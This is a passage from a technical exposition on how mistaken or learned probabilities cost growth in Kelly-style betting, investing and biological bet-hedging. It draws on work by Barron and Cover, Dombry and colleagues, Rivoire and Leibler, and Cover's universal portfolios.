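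In the even-money race, a gambler whose wire is right 80 per cent of the time, but who believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, grows at 0.076 bits per race. Another gambler, whose wire is right 66 per cent of the time and who knows it, grows at 0.075. If the first learns from experience how reliable his wire is, his rate eventually rises to 0.278 bits, while the second can't improve this way because he already knows.

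Kemp and Bettencourt conclude that learning reduces inequality (journal version published in 2023 as *Learning increases growth and reduces inequality in shared noisy environments*). The conclusion relies on their assumption that everyone's signals are equally good. They acknowledge that people in different cities and neighbourhoods have access to different signals, and learning alone doesn't remove that kind of inequality.

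They also calculate how much growth varies from one bet to the next. By this measure, trusting a signal too much is far riskier than trusting it too little, even when average growth is the same. In the even-money race, a gambler who believes the signal is right 55 per cent of the time grows his money at 0.080 bits a race, about as fast as one who believes it is right 95 per cent of the time. But the standard deviation of growth in a single race is 0.12 bits for the first gambler and 1.70 for the second.

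### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) tests how people use side information when money is at stake. The firm gave 118 young adults, nearly all graduate students in finance or business, 50 dollars each. They could bet on American shares and government bonds after reading the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, with the price movements blacked out. The game covered 15 days from 2008 to 2022, and players could take positions many times larger than their capital.

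The players guessed the direction correctly in 51.5 per cent of about 2,000 trades. On average they gained 3.2 per cent, but 45 per cent of them lost money and 16 per cent went bust. On roughly 30 per cent of the days they traded, their positions exceeded 20 times their capital. Elm Wealth puts the typical move in shares on such days at 1.5 to 2 per cent. If each day is an even-money bet on a move of that size, a position of 20 times capital in shares is right for somebody who expects to be correct about two times in three, but the best position for somebody who is correct 51.5 per cent of the time is less than twice capital.

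The players may not have believed they were as accurate as their bets implied. They were playing with somebody else's money for a prize of at most 100 dollars, and some may have enjoyed the risk. Elm Wealth also invited five successful professional traders, who all made money, with an average gain of 130 per cent. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Elm Wealth attributes their success mostly to their bet sizes, but the traders also guessed the direction correctly 63 per cent of the time. Five hand-picked people over 15 days are too small a sample to separate the two explanations.

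### Signals that arrive over time

So far, each period's signal and outcome have been independent of earlier ones. When they aren't, the mutual information between the whole series of signals and the whole series of outcomes can overstate what the signals are worth. Suppose every race is an independent toss-up, and each morning a newspaper prints the previous day's winner. Over n races, the newspapers and the results share n − 1 bits of mutual information. But the gambler has already seen the race it reports, so the newspaper is worth nothing to him.

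The right quantity is directed information, which James Massey introduced to study communication channels with feedback. For signals Y_1, Y_2, … and outcomes X_1, X_2, …, it is

Σ I( X_i ; Y_1, …, Y_i | X_1, …, X_{i−1} ).

Each term measures what the signals received so far add to a forecast that already uses all past outcomes. In *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009) proved that directed information equals the growth gained in a horse race and is an upper bound on the gain in a stock market. They proved the second result by applying Barron and Cover's theorem in each period, with the true distribution conditional on past outcomes and signals and the assumed one conditional on past outcomes alone.

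The mutual information between the two series is the directed information from signals to outcomes plus a second term, which measures how well past outcomes predict later signals. In the newspaper example, the directed information is zero, so all of the mutual information comes from the second term.

In one of their examples, two horses race repeatedly at even money, and the last winner wins again 80 per cent of the time. The gambler has a wire that is right 75 per cent of the time. Past results alone give him a growth rate of 0.278 bits per race. The wire would be worth 0.189 bits to someone who ignored past results, but it adds only 0.123 to his growth because it partly repeats what he already knows. If he could also see the next race's tip, the wire would add 0.158 bits, since the horse that wins the next race has probably won this one too. Seeing all future tips would raise the figure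 to about 0.17 bits, which is the mutual information per race between the tips and the winners.

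## Organisms adapted to the wrong mix of environments

Suppose each seed of a desert plant either germinates this year or survives dormant in the soil until next year. A germinated seed leaves three seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and half of all years are wet. This is the two-horse game with a pocket, where germination is a bet on horse a and dormancy is the pocket. The plant's numbers grow fastest if a quarter of its seeds germinate each year. If all of them germinate, each seed leaves more seeds on average, but the first dry year wipes out the plant.

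In what biologists call bet-hedging, organisms with the same genes develop at random into different types, so that no environment is bad for all of them. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020), biologists first proposed the idea to explain why some seeds of annual plants fail to germinate.

The types of organism correspond to assets, the average number of offspring of each type to its return, and the mix of types at birth to the portfolio. A population inherits its mix rather than choosing it, and natural selection favours mixes that did well in past environments. The assumed distribution Q is therefore the distribution of environments for which the mix would be best. It can differ from the true distribution P if, for example, the climate has changed since the mix evolved.

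If the desert plant is adapted to a climate in which two years in three are wet, half its seeds germinate. Its numbers then double in a wet year and halve in a dry one, so its growth rate is zero when wet and dry years are equally common. A gambler with a growth rate of zero neither gains nor loses money in the long run, apart from luck, but the plant eventually dies out.

### Growth and extinction

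Dombry, Mazza and Bansaye (2011), in *Phenotypic Diversity and Population Growth in a Fluctuating Environment*, model such a population as a branching process, in which each organism leaves a random number of offspring independently of the others. Each generation has three steps:

1. The environment takes a state e, which is the same for every organism and has probability p(e).
2. Each organism of type t leaves a random number of offspring, with average m(t,e).
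3. Each of the offspring becomes type t with probability b(t), whatever its parent's type.

In environment e, the expected size of the population multiplies by

M(e) = Σ b(t) m(t,e),

where the sum runs over the types. The growth rate is the average of ln M(e) over the environments, weighted by p(e). Investors have to trade to restore their proportions after each period, but here the random draw at birth does it. The environments needn't be independent of one another. As long as types are not inherited and organisms can't sense the environment, only the long-run frequencies p(e) affect the growth rate.

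An investor's wealth can shrink forever without reaching zero, but a population consists of whole organisms, so it can die out. Dombry and colleagues use an earlier classification theorem to show that a population with a negative growth rate dies out with probability one. The same is true at a growth rate of exactly zero, unless every organism always leaves exactly one descendant. At that rate, the desert plant's numbers swing over an ever wider range until they reach zero. If the growth rate is positive, the population may survive if environments in which almost nothing reproduces are rare enough. If it survives, it grows at that rate in the long run.

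Dombry and colleagues prove that a mix b is best exactly when

Σ p(e) m(t,e)/M(e) ≤ 1 for every type t.

This is the same Kuhn-Tucker condition, with the population's growth factor in place of the investor's wealth factor. Dombry and colleagues also show that the best mix generally needs no more types than there are environments. They compare this to the ecological rule that two species cannot share a niche for long.

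### The bound for populations

The proof for stock markets carries over because the optimality condition is the same. If environments follow P, a population whose mix is best for Q loses at most D(P||Q) per generation compared with one whose mix is best for P. Dombry and colleagues don't mention relative entropy, but Rivoire and Leibler prove this result and call it the maladjustment bound. Their version also covers organisms that respond to signals from the environment.

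If a population's best possible growth rate is greater than D(P||Q), the bound implies that the population adapted to Q still has a positive growth rate, so it can survive. A relative entropy above that rate doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Suppose there are two equally common environments and two types, and an organism leaves 1.2 offspring on average when it matches the environment and 1.1 when it doesn't. Every mix of the two types then grows at a rate within 0.001 nats per generation of the best, even the mix adapted to a world in which the second environment never occurs.

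### Two environments

Dombry and colleagues give an example in which the types differ more. It again has two equally common environments and two types, but an organism leaves 1.5 offspring on average if its type matches the environment and 0.6 if it doesn't. With the best mix, half of each type, the population multiplies by 1.05 in either environment, so it grows at ln 1.05, or 0.049 nats per generation.

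A population of a single type multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6, depending on the environment, and shrinks by about 5 per cent a generation in the long run, so neither type can survive without the other. Yet each type leaves 1.05 offspring on average across the two environments, the same as the mixed population, so mixing helps only by removing the variation.

The expected size of the single-type population, averaged over all possible sequences of environments, rises by 5 per cent every generation, although the population is certain to die out. Dombry and colleagues therefore calculate growth for a typical sequence instead.

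The table shows populations adapted to different chances of environment 1, whose true chance is one half. Rates are in nats per generation. The last column gives the expected size of a population that starts with 1,000 organisms and spends 50 generations in each environment.

| Chance of environment 1 to which the mix is adapted | Share born as type 1 | Growth rate | Growth loss | Relative entropy | Expected size after 100 generations |
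|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 50 per cent | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 131,500 |
| 0.6 | 73 per cent | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 17,100 |
| 0.7 | 97 per cent | −0.038 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 100 per cent | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.511 | 5 |

A population adapted to a probability of 0.6 can survive, but one with the best mix would be nearly eight times as large after 100 generations. A population adapted to 0.7 dies out. The growth rate reaches zero at about 0.65 and 0.35, so a population dies out if its error exceeds about 15 percentage points in either direction.

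In the first three rows, the loss equals the relative entropy. A population adapted to a chance q between 2/7 and 5/7 multiplies by 2.1q in environment 1 and by 2.1(1 − q) in environment 2, just as a gambler's money does in a horse race where each horse pays 2.1 for 1 and the gambler stakes everything. Above 5/7, every organism is born as type 1, so the loss stops rising at 0.101 nats. This limit has the same effect as the borrowing limit in the stock market, but it doesn't stop the decline of this population, which is already shrinking.

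A wrong mix also affects which types are common among a population's ancestors. Dombry and colleagues work out the types of the ancestors of an organism chosen at random from a large population. Successful types have more descendants, so they are over-represented among ancestors. In the population with the best mix, half the organisms match their environment in each generation, but 5/7 of the ancestors did. Over many generations these advantages even out between the types, so each type is as common among ancestors as it is at birth, as the optimality condition requires. In the population adapted to 0.6, 73 per cent of organisms are born as type 1, but only about 70 per cent of ancestors were of that type, because the population produces too many type 1 organisms.

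### A trait that varies continuously

Dombry and colleagues also analyse an example by Haccou and Iwasa in which both the environment and the organisms vary along a scale. The environment could be the spring temperature, and an organism's trait the temperature that suits it best. Temperatures follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. An organism with trait t leaves

K exp( −(t − e)²/(2τ²) )

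offspring on average at temperature e. K is the number it leaves at its ideal temperature, and τ is its tolerance, which measures how far the temperature can stray before reproduction suffers badly.

If s is no greater than τ, every organism in the best population has the same trait, equal to the average temperature. If s is greater than τ, the traits should follow a normal distribution around that average with variance s² − τ². The tolerance and the spread of traits together then match the spread of temperatures, and the population's growth factor at each temperature is a fixed multiple of that temperature's probability density.

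This fixed multiple makes the loss equal to the relative entropy. If the true and assumed standard deviations are both at least τ, the growth factors of the best population and the wrongly adapted one are the same constant times p(e) and q(e). Their ratio is p(e)/q(e) at every temperature, which is the condition for equality. If the true distribution has mean μ_P and standard deviation s_P, and the assumed one has μ_Q and s_Q, the loss is

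D(P||Q) = ln( s_Q/s_P ) + ( s_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)² )/( 2 s_Q² ) − ½.

In the next table, organisms have a tolerance of 1 degree and leave 4 offspring at their ideal temperature. The true standard deviation of the temperature is 2 degrees, and each population is adapted to the true average temperature. Rates are in nats per generation.

| Standard deviation to which the population is adapted | Standard deviation of traits | Growth rate | Growth loss | Relative entropy |
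|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.614 | 0.807 | 6.114 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.614 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2 (true) | 1.73 | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.87 | −0.125 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

A population adapted to half the true variability loses far more growth than one adapted to twice the true variability, though both die out here. An error in the average can also be fatal. If a population has the right spread of traits and the climate then warms by 1 degree, growth falls by 0.125 nats and the population can still survive, but it dies out if the warming exceeds about 1.24 degrees.

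Rivoire (2015), in *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics*, explains the first row of the table with a formula containing the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the trait distribution blurred by the organisms' tolerance. The blurred distribution can't be narrower than the tolerance. Tolerance therefore acts as a hedge in every organism, and a population adapted to a very steady climate can't get rid of it.

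If the true and assumed standard deviations are both below the tolerance, an error in the standard deviation has no effect, because the best population has a single trait in either case. An error in the average still reduces growth, but by less than the bound. For example, if the temperature has a standard deviation of half a degree and the organisms' tolerance is 1 degree, a population whose trait is 1 degree off loses 0.5 nats per generation, which is less than the relative entropy of 2 nats.

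### Evidence from real organisms

Tal and Tran list several likely cases of bet-hedging. Gremer and Venable found that delayed germination in desert winter annuals meets proposed criteria for adaptive bet-hedging. Some bacteria in a colony persist through antibiotic treatment, at a rate that seems tuned to how often the environment changes. Tal and Tran still consider real cases hard to identify in the wild. Organisms that look like random variants of one strategy may have different genes, each suited to different conditions. Cells with identical genes can also specialise in a stable environment, where they have nothing to hedge against.

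Comparing a population with theory also requires knowing how many offspring each type leaves in each environment, including the environments that don't suit it, because the best mix depends on these numbers. According to Tal and Tran, biologists often assume that the best mix is proportional betting, which produces each type in proportion to how often its environment occurs. This is right only if every type dies outside its own environment. In the example with 1.5 and 0.6 offspring, the best mix has 73 per cent of type 1 when environment 1 occurs 60 per cent of the time. A biologist who expected 60 per cent would wrongly conclude that a population with this mix was badly adapted.

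Natural populations probably aren't exactly at the optimum either, because small errors have little effect on growth. When the two environments are equally common, a population with 55 per cent of type 1 loses only 0.0009 nats per generation. A competitor with the ideal mix would take about 750 generations to double its numbers relative to this population. Selection against such a small error is weak, and the mix of environments may well change before selection has much effect.

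### Sensing the environment

Organisms that can sense their environment may be able to do better than a fixed mix. In a second version of their two-environment example, Dombry and colleagues let the mix of types at birth depend on the current environment, though the offspring will reproduce in the next one. If successive environments are independent, this doesn't help. If the environment changes with probability c each generation, the best response depends on c:

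- If c is at most 2/7, all offspring should match the current environment.
- If c is between 2/7 and 5/7, the population should produce both types.
- If c is at least 5/7, all offspring should match the other environment.

When c is 0.1, the best response grows at 0.314 nats per generation, more than six times the rate of the best fixed mix.

A population can also respond to a real signal as if it were more reliable than it is. Suppose it evolved where changes were rare, so all its offspring match the current environment. If changes become more frequent, its growth falls. Once c exceeds about 0.39, it would do better if it sensed nothing and produced a half-and-half mix of offspring. Above about 0.44, it dies out.

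As with investors, organisms may waste some of the information in a signal. In the temperature example, if the temperatures in successive generations have a correlation of one half, the mutual information between the present and next temperatures is 0.144 nats. If the standard deviation of the temperature is twice the tolerance, sensing adds exactly this much to growth. If it is half the tolerance, sensing adds only 0.031 nats, because most organisms would reproduce well without it.

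### A sensor for every organism

So far, every organism has received the same signal. But each bacterium, for example, has its own receptors, with their own errors. Rivoire and Leibler show that this can make sensing more valuable than the mutual information between the environment and the signal that one organism receives. An investor can't gain this extra value, because he bets all his money using the same tip.

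In one model, only organisms that match the environment survive, and one of the two environments is rare, occurring one generation in ten. Suppose all the organisms receive the same signal, which is right nine times in ten, so any error misleads them all. A signal for the rare environment is right only half the time, because false alarms are as common as true ones. The best population therefore responds to that signal by producing half of each type. Using the shared signal adds 0.146 nats per generation to growth, which equals the mutual information between the signal and the environment.

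If organisms make errors independently, at the same rate, and each follows its own signal, nine tenths of the population have the right type in every generation. The loss compared with perfect foresight is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, whereas a population without signals loses 0.325. Sensing therefore reduces the loss by 0.220 nats, about 50% more than when errors are shared.

The extra value comes from the size of the population. One organism can't tell whether its signal is right, but in a large population either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of organisms receive the signal for the rare environment, and the proportion shows which environment has occurred. The value of sensing therefore still can't exceed the mutual information between the environment and the cue that reaches the whole population. In this example, that cue is perfect, so the limit is 0.325 nats. Rivoire and Leibler prove that the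 value always lies between the mutual information for one organism's signal and that for the shared cue.

The organisms in this example act as if their signals were infallible, which is the best strategy as long as the error rate is no higher than the frequency of the rarer environment. A gambler who did the same would be ruined by the first wrong tip, but the organisms' mistakes produce diversity that the population would otherwise need to create in some other way. The effect can be even larger when the environment varies continuously. In a model by Rivoire in which the sensors' noise is as variable as the environment, individual sensing is worth 0.790 nats, while the mutual information is 0.347 nats.

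The relative-entropy bound still holds when organisms have individual sensors. If a population is adapted to the wrong frequencies of environments but its response suits the accuracy of its sensors, it loses at most D(P||Q) in growth rate compared with the best response for the true frequencies.

### Inherited types

Offspring often resemble their parents, which makes growth much harder to calculate. The population's composition then depends on its whole history, so the current environment and a fixed mix no longer determine its growth factor. Dombry and colleagues have no explicit formula for the long-run growth rate in this case, only a lower bound based on the average logarithm of the number of offspring along a random line of descent. Rivoire and Leibler's proof of the maladjustment bound doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that environments are independent and types are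 not inherited.

One solvable exception is the case where only the matching type survives in each environment. All the survivors then have the type that suited the last environment, so their type shows which environment it was. The calculation is the same as for a horse race in which the gambler remembers the last winner. Suppose there are two environments and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. The population grows fastest if 10 per cent of its offspring switch type. Switching 20 per cent lowers growth by 0.037 nats per generation, and switching 5 per cent lowers it by 0.021. Both losses are relative entropies. A population that never switches dies out at the first change.

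Rivoire and Leibler also solve the case where mismatched types survive but each environment lasts long enough for the matching type to take over. Without sensing, the loss from wrong switching rates is again a relative entropy, which is the sum of a part from errors about which environment will come next and a part from errors about when the change will come. Even with the best switching rates, a population grows more slowly after each change until the newly favoured type becomes common. Rivoire gives an exact growth formula for a different case, where traits, temperatures and signals all follow normal distributions and offspring partly inherit their parents' traits.

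### Many places and limited time

The growth rate used so far applies to a population that experiences a single sequence of environments. Rivoire and Leibler point out that a species may live in many separate places, each with its own sequence. In the limit of infinitely many places, the total population grows at the logarithm of the average growth factor, because a few exceptionally lucky places make up for the rest. In the example with 1.5 and 0.6 offspring, every mix has an average growth factor of 1.05 when the environments are equally common. A population with the wrong mix would then lose no growth overall, even if it would die out in any single place.

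Tal and Tran object that evolution doesn't have unlimited time. A lineage with the highest long-run growth rate can fall behind for many generations, or become so small that it dies out before its advantage shows. In one of their simulations, a log-optimal lineage and a more cautious one could still overtake each other after about 500 generations. They also note that the strategy most likely to beat a particular rival by a given date depends on both the rival and the date, and isn't always the log-optimal one.

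Even a well-adapted population may well die out if it starts small. The half-and-half mix in the two-environment example grows by 5 per cent a generation. If the number of offspring of each type follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, a single founder's line has about a 92 per cent chance of dying out. With ten founders the chance is about 44 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 0.03 per cent. The growth rate is the same in all three cases, so a bound on lost growth doesn't measure the difference in extinction risk.

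Tal and Tran account for time limits and extinction with a game between two lineages in the same changing environment. A lineage wins if it stays above an extinction threshold and its rival either falls below the threshold or is smaller after a fixed number of generations. Both starting sizes are random with the same average, much like the fair bet that Cover and Thomas's investor makes to be ahead after one period. The random sizes prevent a lineage from winning most of the time by a tiny margin.

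Tal and Tran find that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium in which neither lineage randomises its choice of strategy. In that equilibrium, both lineages use the log-optimal mix, and neither can improve its chances by changing its mix alone. The result holds for any number of generations, provided the risk of extinction is low. It supports using the growth rate as a measure of fitness over limited periods, but only for populations large enough, or environments mild enough, to keep that risk low.

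## Learning the probabilities while betting

A gambler who doesn't know the true probabilities can record the results and revise his beliefs as he goes. While he learns, he loses some growth because his beliefs are still partly wrong. Barron and Cover extended their theorem to whole sequences of bets, which puts a limit on that loss.

### The bound for a whole sequence

Write P^n for the true distribution of the sequence of outcomes X_1, …, X_n, and Q^n for the assumed one. Each outcome may depend on earlier ones. Before period i, the investor looks at the outcomes so far and holds the best portfolio for what Q^n predicts next. A better-informed investor does the same with P^n. If their wealth after n periods is Ŝ_n and S*_n, then

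0 ≤ E log( S*_n / Ŝ_n ) ≤ D(P^n||Q^n).

The bound covers learning because any rule for revising beliefs defines a distribution over sequences. The probability the rule gives to a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in turn.

The proof applies the one-period theorem to each period, given the outcomes so far. In period i, the expected shortfall is at most the relative entropy between the two conditional distributions of X_i. The chain rule then adds up these limits. The probability of a sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, so

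log( p(x_1, …, x_n) / q(x_1, …, x_n) ) = Σ log( p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) / q(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ).

Averaging both sides under P^n shows that D(P^n||Q^n) equals the sum of the expected one-period relative entropies. In a race where the gambler bets all their money, the loss in each period equals its upper bound, so the total loss does too. The 3.18 bits that a gambler loses by not counting cards is an example of such a total.

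### Two horses and an unknown chance

Suppose two horses race repeatedly, and the gambler knows only that horse a has the same chance of winning each time. *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* gives the formula for a simple rule, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate, which adds half a win to each horse's record:

estimated chance of a = (wins of a so far + ½) / (races so far + 1).

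The estimate starts at ½. If a wins the first race, it rises to ¾, and if a then loses the second, it returns to ½. In each race, the gambler bets a share of his wealth equal to the current estimate on a and the rest on the other horse.

Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, proved a result that limits what this gambler can lose. Compare him with someone who sees all n results in advance but has to stake the same share on a in every race. The learner's wealth is smaller by a factor of at most 2√(n+1), whatever the order of the winners. In bits, the cost is at most

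½ log₂(n + 1) + 1.

A gambler who knows the true chance also stakes the same share on every race, so he can't do better than one who chooses the best fixed share in hindsight. The limit on how far the learner can fall behind therefore applies to both. After 1,000 races, that limit is 5.98 bits, or 0.006 bits per race.

The table shows the growth lost at even money when horse a has a 0.6 chance of winning and wins exactly 60 per cent of the races. All figures are in bits.

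| Races | Total growth if the chance is known | Total cost of learning | Limit on the total cost | Cost per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 3.65 | 4.33 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 29.05 | 5.31 | 5.98 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 290.49 | 6.97 | 7.64 | 0.0007 |

The growth lost early on matters when the advantage is small. After 100 races, 1,000 coins have become 7,490 for the gambler who knows the chance but only 596 for the learner, who would have done better not to bet. The learner needs about 100 races before his expected log growth turns positive. After 1,000 races, each starting coin has become about 14 million for the learner and about 556 million for the gambler who knows the chance.

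The half in ½ log n comes from the rule for small errors. In a two-horse race, an error ε in the probability p reduces growth by about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. After i races, the squared error of the observed frequency averages p(1 − p)/i, so the expected loss on the next race is about 1/(2i) nats, whatever p is. Over n races, these losses add up to about ½ ln n. With m horses, the gambler has m − 1 probabilities to learn, and the total loss is about ((m − 1)/2) ln n.

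*Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) cites a proof by Krichevsky that, for every rule, some true distribution makes the expected total growth lost at least (m − 1)/2 times log n, up to a constant, so no rule can do better than this in general. Laplace's older rule, which adds a whole win to each horse's record, loses twice as much in the worst case. If horse a wins all of 1,000 races, Laplace's rule loses 10.0 bits and the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate loses 5.8. But if a wins 600, Laplace's rule loses slightly less, at 4.7 bits against 5.3.

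### The same growth rate with less wealth

Barron and Cover also proved a general result about learning in a stock market. Suppose the periods are independent and share an unknown distribution P. Before each period i, the investor forms an estimate P̂_i from past returns and holds the best portfolio for it. The result requires the expected relative entropies, averaged over the first n periods, to shrink to zero:

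(1/n) Σ E D(P||P̂_i) → 0.

The investor then has the same long-run growth rate as someone who knew P from the start.

One half of the proof shows that the learner can't get far ahead. By the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the ratio Ŝ_n/S*_n has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 2^(nε) with probability at most 2^(−nε). The other half shows that he can't fall far behind. The probability that S*_n/Ŝ_n exceeds 2^(nε) is at most

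( average cost per period + 1/n ) / ε,

where the sequence theorem limits the average cost. The extra 1/n allows for the times when the learner is ahead. For any fixed ε, both probabilities shrink to zero.

The learner matches the long-run growth rate of the gambler who knows the chance, but ends up with less wealth. In the race above, the gambler who knows the chance has 40 times the learner's wealth after 1,000 races and 125 times after 10,000. This ratio grows only like the square root of the number of races, so its effect on the growth rate shrinks toward zero.

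### Why raw frequencies fail

Without the added half-wins, the gambler is certain to go broke. If he stakes according to the raw frequencies, he puts everything on the first winner from the second race onwards, and loses it all as soon as the other horse wins. When a's chance is 0.6 and he splits his money evenly on the first race, he has a 48 per cent chance of losing everything in the second.

The raw frequencies converge to the true chances, but the expected relative entropy is still infinite at every stage, so Barron and Cover's condition fails. However many races the bettor has watched, there was some chance that one horse would win them all, in which case his estimate gives the other horse no chance.

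*Portfolio Choice Based on the Empirical Distribution* (Morvai, 1992) solved the problem for stock markets. The investor finds the portfolio that would be best if the next return were equally likely to be any of the past ones, and mixes it with an equal split over all the stocks. The weight on the equal split shrinks to zero over time. If returns are independent and share a distribution with a finite best growth rate, this strategy reaches that rate with probability one. Morvai had earlier shown that the investor doesn't need the equal split if no stock can become worthless.

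The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate is a mixture of the same kind. After n races, it gives weight n/(n + 1) to the observed frequency and 1/(n + 1) to an even split.

### How cautious to be

Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023), in *Playing it safe*, argue that organisms with little information should lean towards simpler models of the world, because small errors in estimating them do less damage. With two environments, the simplest model gives each a chance of one half. Their estimate is

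N_0/(N_0 + N) × ½ + N/(N_0 + N) × observed frequency,

where N is the number of past environments that the organism remembers and N_0 sets its caution. Raw frequencies correspond to N_0 = 0, and the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate to N_0 = 1.

A simulation compared three populations of bacteria that remembered the last five environments. Each bacterium was either a type that grows in good conditions or a type that survives antibiotics. A single antibiotic episode wiped out the population that used raw frequencies. The most cautious population lost the least and recovered first, but a moderately cautious one later overtook it. A population that always produced equal numbers of the two types would survive but never grow.

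Fleig and Balasubramanian conclude that there is a best level of caution between these extremes, but finding it requires the knowledge about the environment that the organism is trying to gain. Their growth formula is the same as that of an even-money race, so if nine environments in ten are good, the best growth rate is 0.531 bits per period. With a memory of five periods, a population with N_0 = 1 loses 0.068 bits per period on average, and one with N_0 = 4 loses 0.151. These losses never shrink, because the population forgets old evidence as fast as it gathers new.

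### Universal portfolios

An investor can also do without probabilities. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover 1996, first published in 1991) makes no statistical assumption about prices and allows for crashes like those of 1929 and 1987. Its benchmark is the best constant rebalanced portfolio in hindsight. A constant rebalanced portfolio returns to the same proportions b after every period.

Cover's strategy resembles dividing the initial money equally among managers, one for every possible b, and leaving each to rebalance to that b. The investor's total wealth is then the average of what all the managers have:

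Ŝ_n = average over b of S_n(b).

In practice Cover's investor trades a single portfolio, the average of all the b's weighted by how much money each would have made so far. The best portfolios come to hold most of the weight, so his wealth eventually grows at nearly their rate. If the periods are independent and identically distributed, and the best portfolio is unique and holds every stock, his growth rate approaches the best one with probability one.

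Cover and Ordentlich prove their limit by comparing any market with a horse race. With m stocks and n days, there are m^n ways to pick one stock for each day. Each of these sequences has an imaginary account that keeps all its money in the chosen stock every day. Holding fixed proportions b is equivalent to dividing the initial money among these accounts, where the account for stocks j_1, …, j_n gets a share b_{j_1} × … × b_{j_n}. The universal portfolio divides the money among the same accounts in different shares.

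Money in a given account earns the same return under either strategy, so the ratio of the two investors' total wealth can't exceed the largest ratio between their shares in any one account. These shares don't depend on prices, so the same limit applies in every market. A horse race is the worst case because only one account survives, so the wealth ratio can reach this limit. If the investor gives extra initial weight to lopsided portfolios in a particular way, his strategy in a race is the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate, and in any market he falls behind the best fixed portfolio by a factor of at most 2(n+1)^((m−1)/2). With equal initial weights, the factor is at most (n+1)^(m−1).

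According to *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024), Krichevsky and Trofimov, writing in terms of data compression, proved in 1981 that their estimate is optimal for random sequences, and Xie and Barron extended the result to individual sequences in 2000.

The investor may also have less to learn with the universal portfolio. Suppose the investor can hold cash and a stock that can double, stay flat or halve. Estimating the distribution means learning two probabilities, and the growth lost over 1,000 periods is at most 10.97 bits. With the universal portfolio, the investor has to learn only the proportion to hold in the stock, and the limit is 5.98 bits.

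Cover tested the strategy on daily prices for pairs of American stocks over the 22 years to 1985. The table shows the factor by which each investment multiplied the starting money.

| Pair | First stock | Second stock | Universal portfolio | Best fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark | 8.9 | 4.1 | 38.7 | 73.6 |
| Commercial Metals and Mei Corp | 52.0 | 22.9 | 72.6 | 103.0 |

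The first pair shows the strategy at its best, because Cover chose those stocks for their volatility and ignored trading costs. With IBM and Coca-Cola, which rose and fell together, the universal portfolio barely beat the stocks. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the investor adds stocks. With 100 stocks and 5,000 trading days, it limits the shortfall only to about 609 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

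The limit describes the worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) combine strategies so that the loss never exceeds the order of ln n, and eventually grows only like ln ln n when the bets are fair and keep varying. They also point out that an investor who splits his money equally between two strategies loses at most one bit relative to the better one, since half his money was in it from the start.

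The best fixed portfolio is a weak benchmark if the market changes. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (2026) compares the investor with someone who switches between fixed portfolios with perfect hindsight. If that person switches S times among d assets over T periods, the investor's shortfall in log wealth is of the order of d(S + 1) ln(dT), so each switch adds about as much to the shortfall as learning from scratch.

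### When one race depends on the last

More data doesn't help a gambler whose model leaves out something important. Suppose the winner of each race depends on the previous winner, as in a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one. The gambler knows how often each horse wins overall but treats the races as independent. He loses nothing on the first race. On each later race, he ignores the last winner, which is a free piece of side information, so his loss is the mutual information between successive winners. In total,

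D(P^n||Q^n) = (n − 1) I(X_1;X_2).

Two horses race repeatedly at even money, and the winner changes from one race to the next with probability 0.1. Each horse wins half the races overall, so a gambler who uses only these frequencies stakes half on each and never gains or loses. A gambler who stakes 90 per cent on the last winner and 10 per cent on the other horse gains an average of 0.531 bits per race, which is the mutual information between successive winners. Over 1,000 races, the first gambler misses about 530 bits of growth. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate doesn't help him, because it converges to one half.

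He can fix this by keeping two records, one for races after a win by horse a and one for races after a win by the other horse, and applying the estimate to each separately. Cover and Ordentlich's theorem on side information applies to this method. Over 1,000 races, he loses at most about 11 bits by having to learn the probabilities, which is small compared with the 530 bits to be gained. Keeping a separate record for every pattern of the last five winners would gain him nothing more in this race, and with 32 records to fill, the limit on his loss would rise to about 112 bits.

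A gambler also loses growth while learning how to use tips. Suppose the races are independent and the tips he gets by private wire are right 60 per cent of the time, but he doesn't know how reliable they are. If he keeps a separate record for each possible tip, he needs about 200 races before the growth gained from the tips makes up for the growth lost while learning what they mean.

Györfi, Ottucsák and Walk (2014), in *The growth optimal investment strategy is secure, too*, report that some methods reach the highest possible growth rate in any stationary and ergodic market (roughly, one whose statistical patterns stay the same and show up in a long enough record), without assuming a particular form of dependence. But growth may approach its long-run rate very slowly. Even for an investor who knows the distribution, they find no general limit on how slowly this happens, unless the market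 has a simpler structure, such as that of a Markov chain.

### A truth known only to lie in a set

A gambler who has to bet before he can learn much may still know that the true distribution is one of several. He can then choose Q to minimise the largest relative entropy between any of these distributions and Q. In a race this minimises his largest possible growth loss, and in other markets it minimises the upper bound on that loss.

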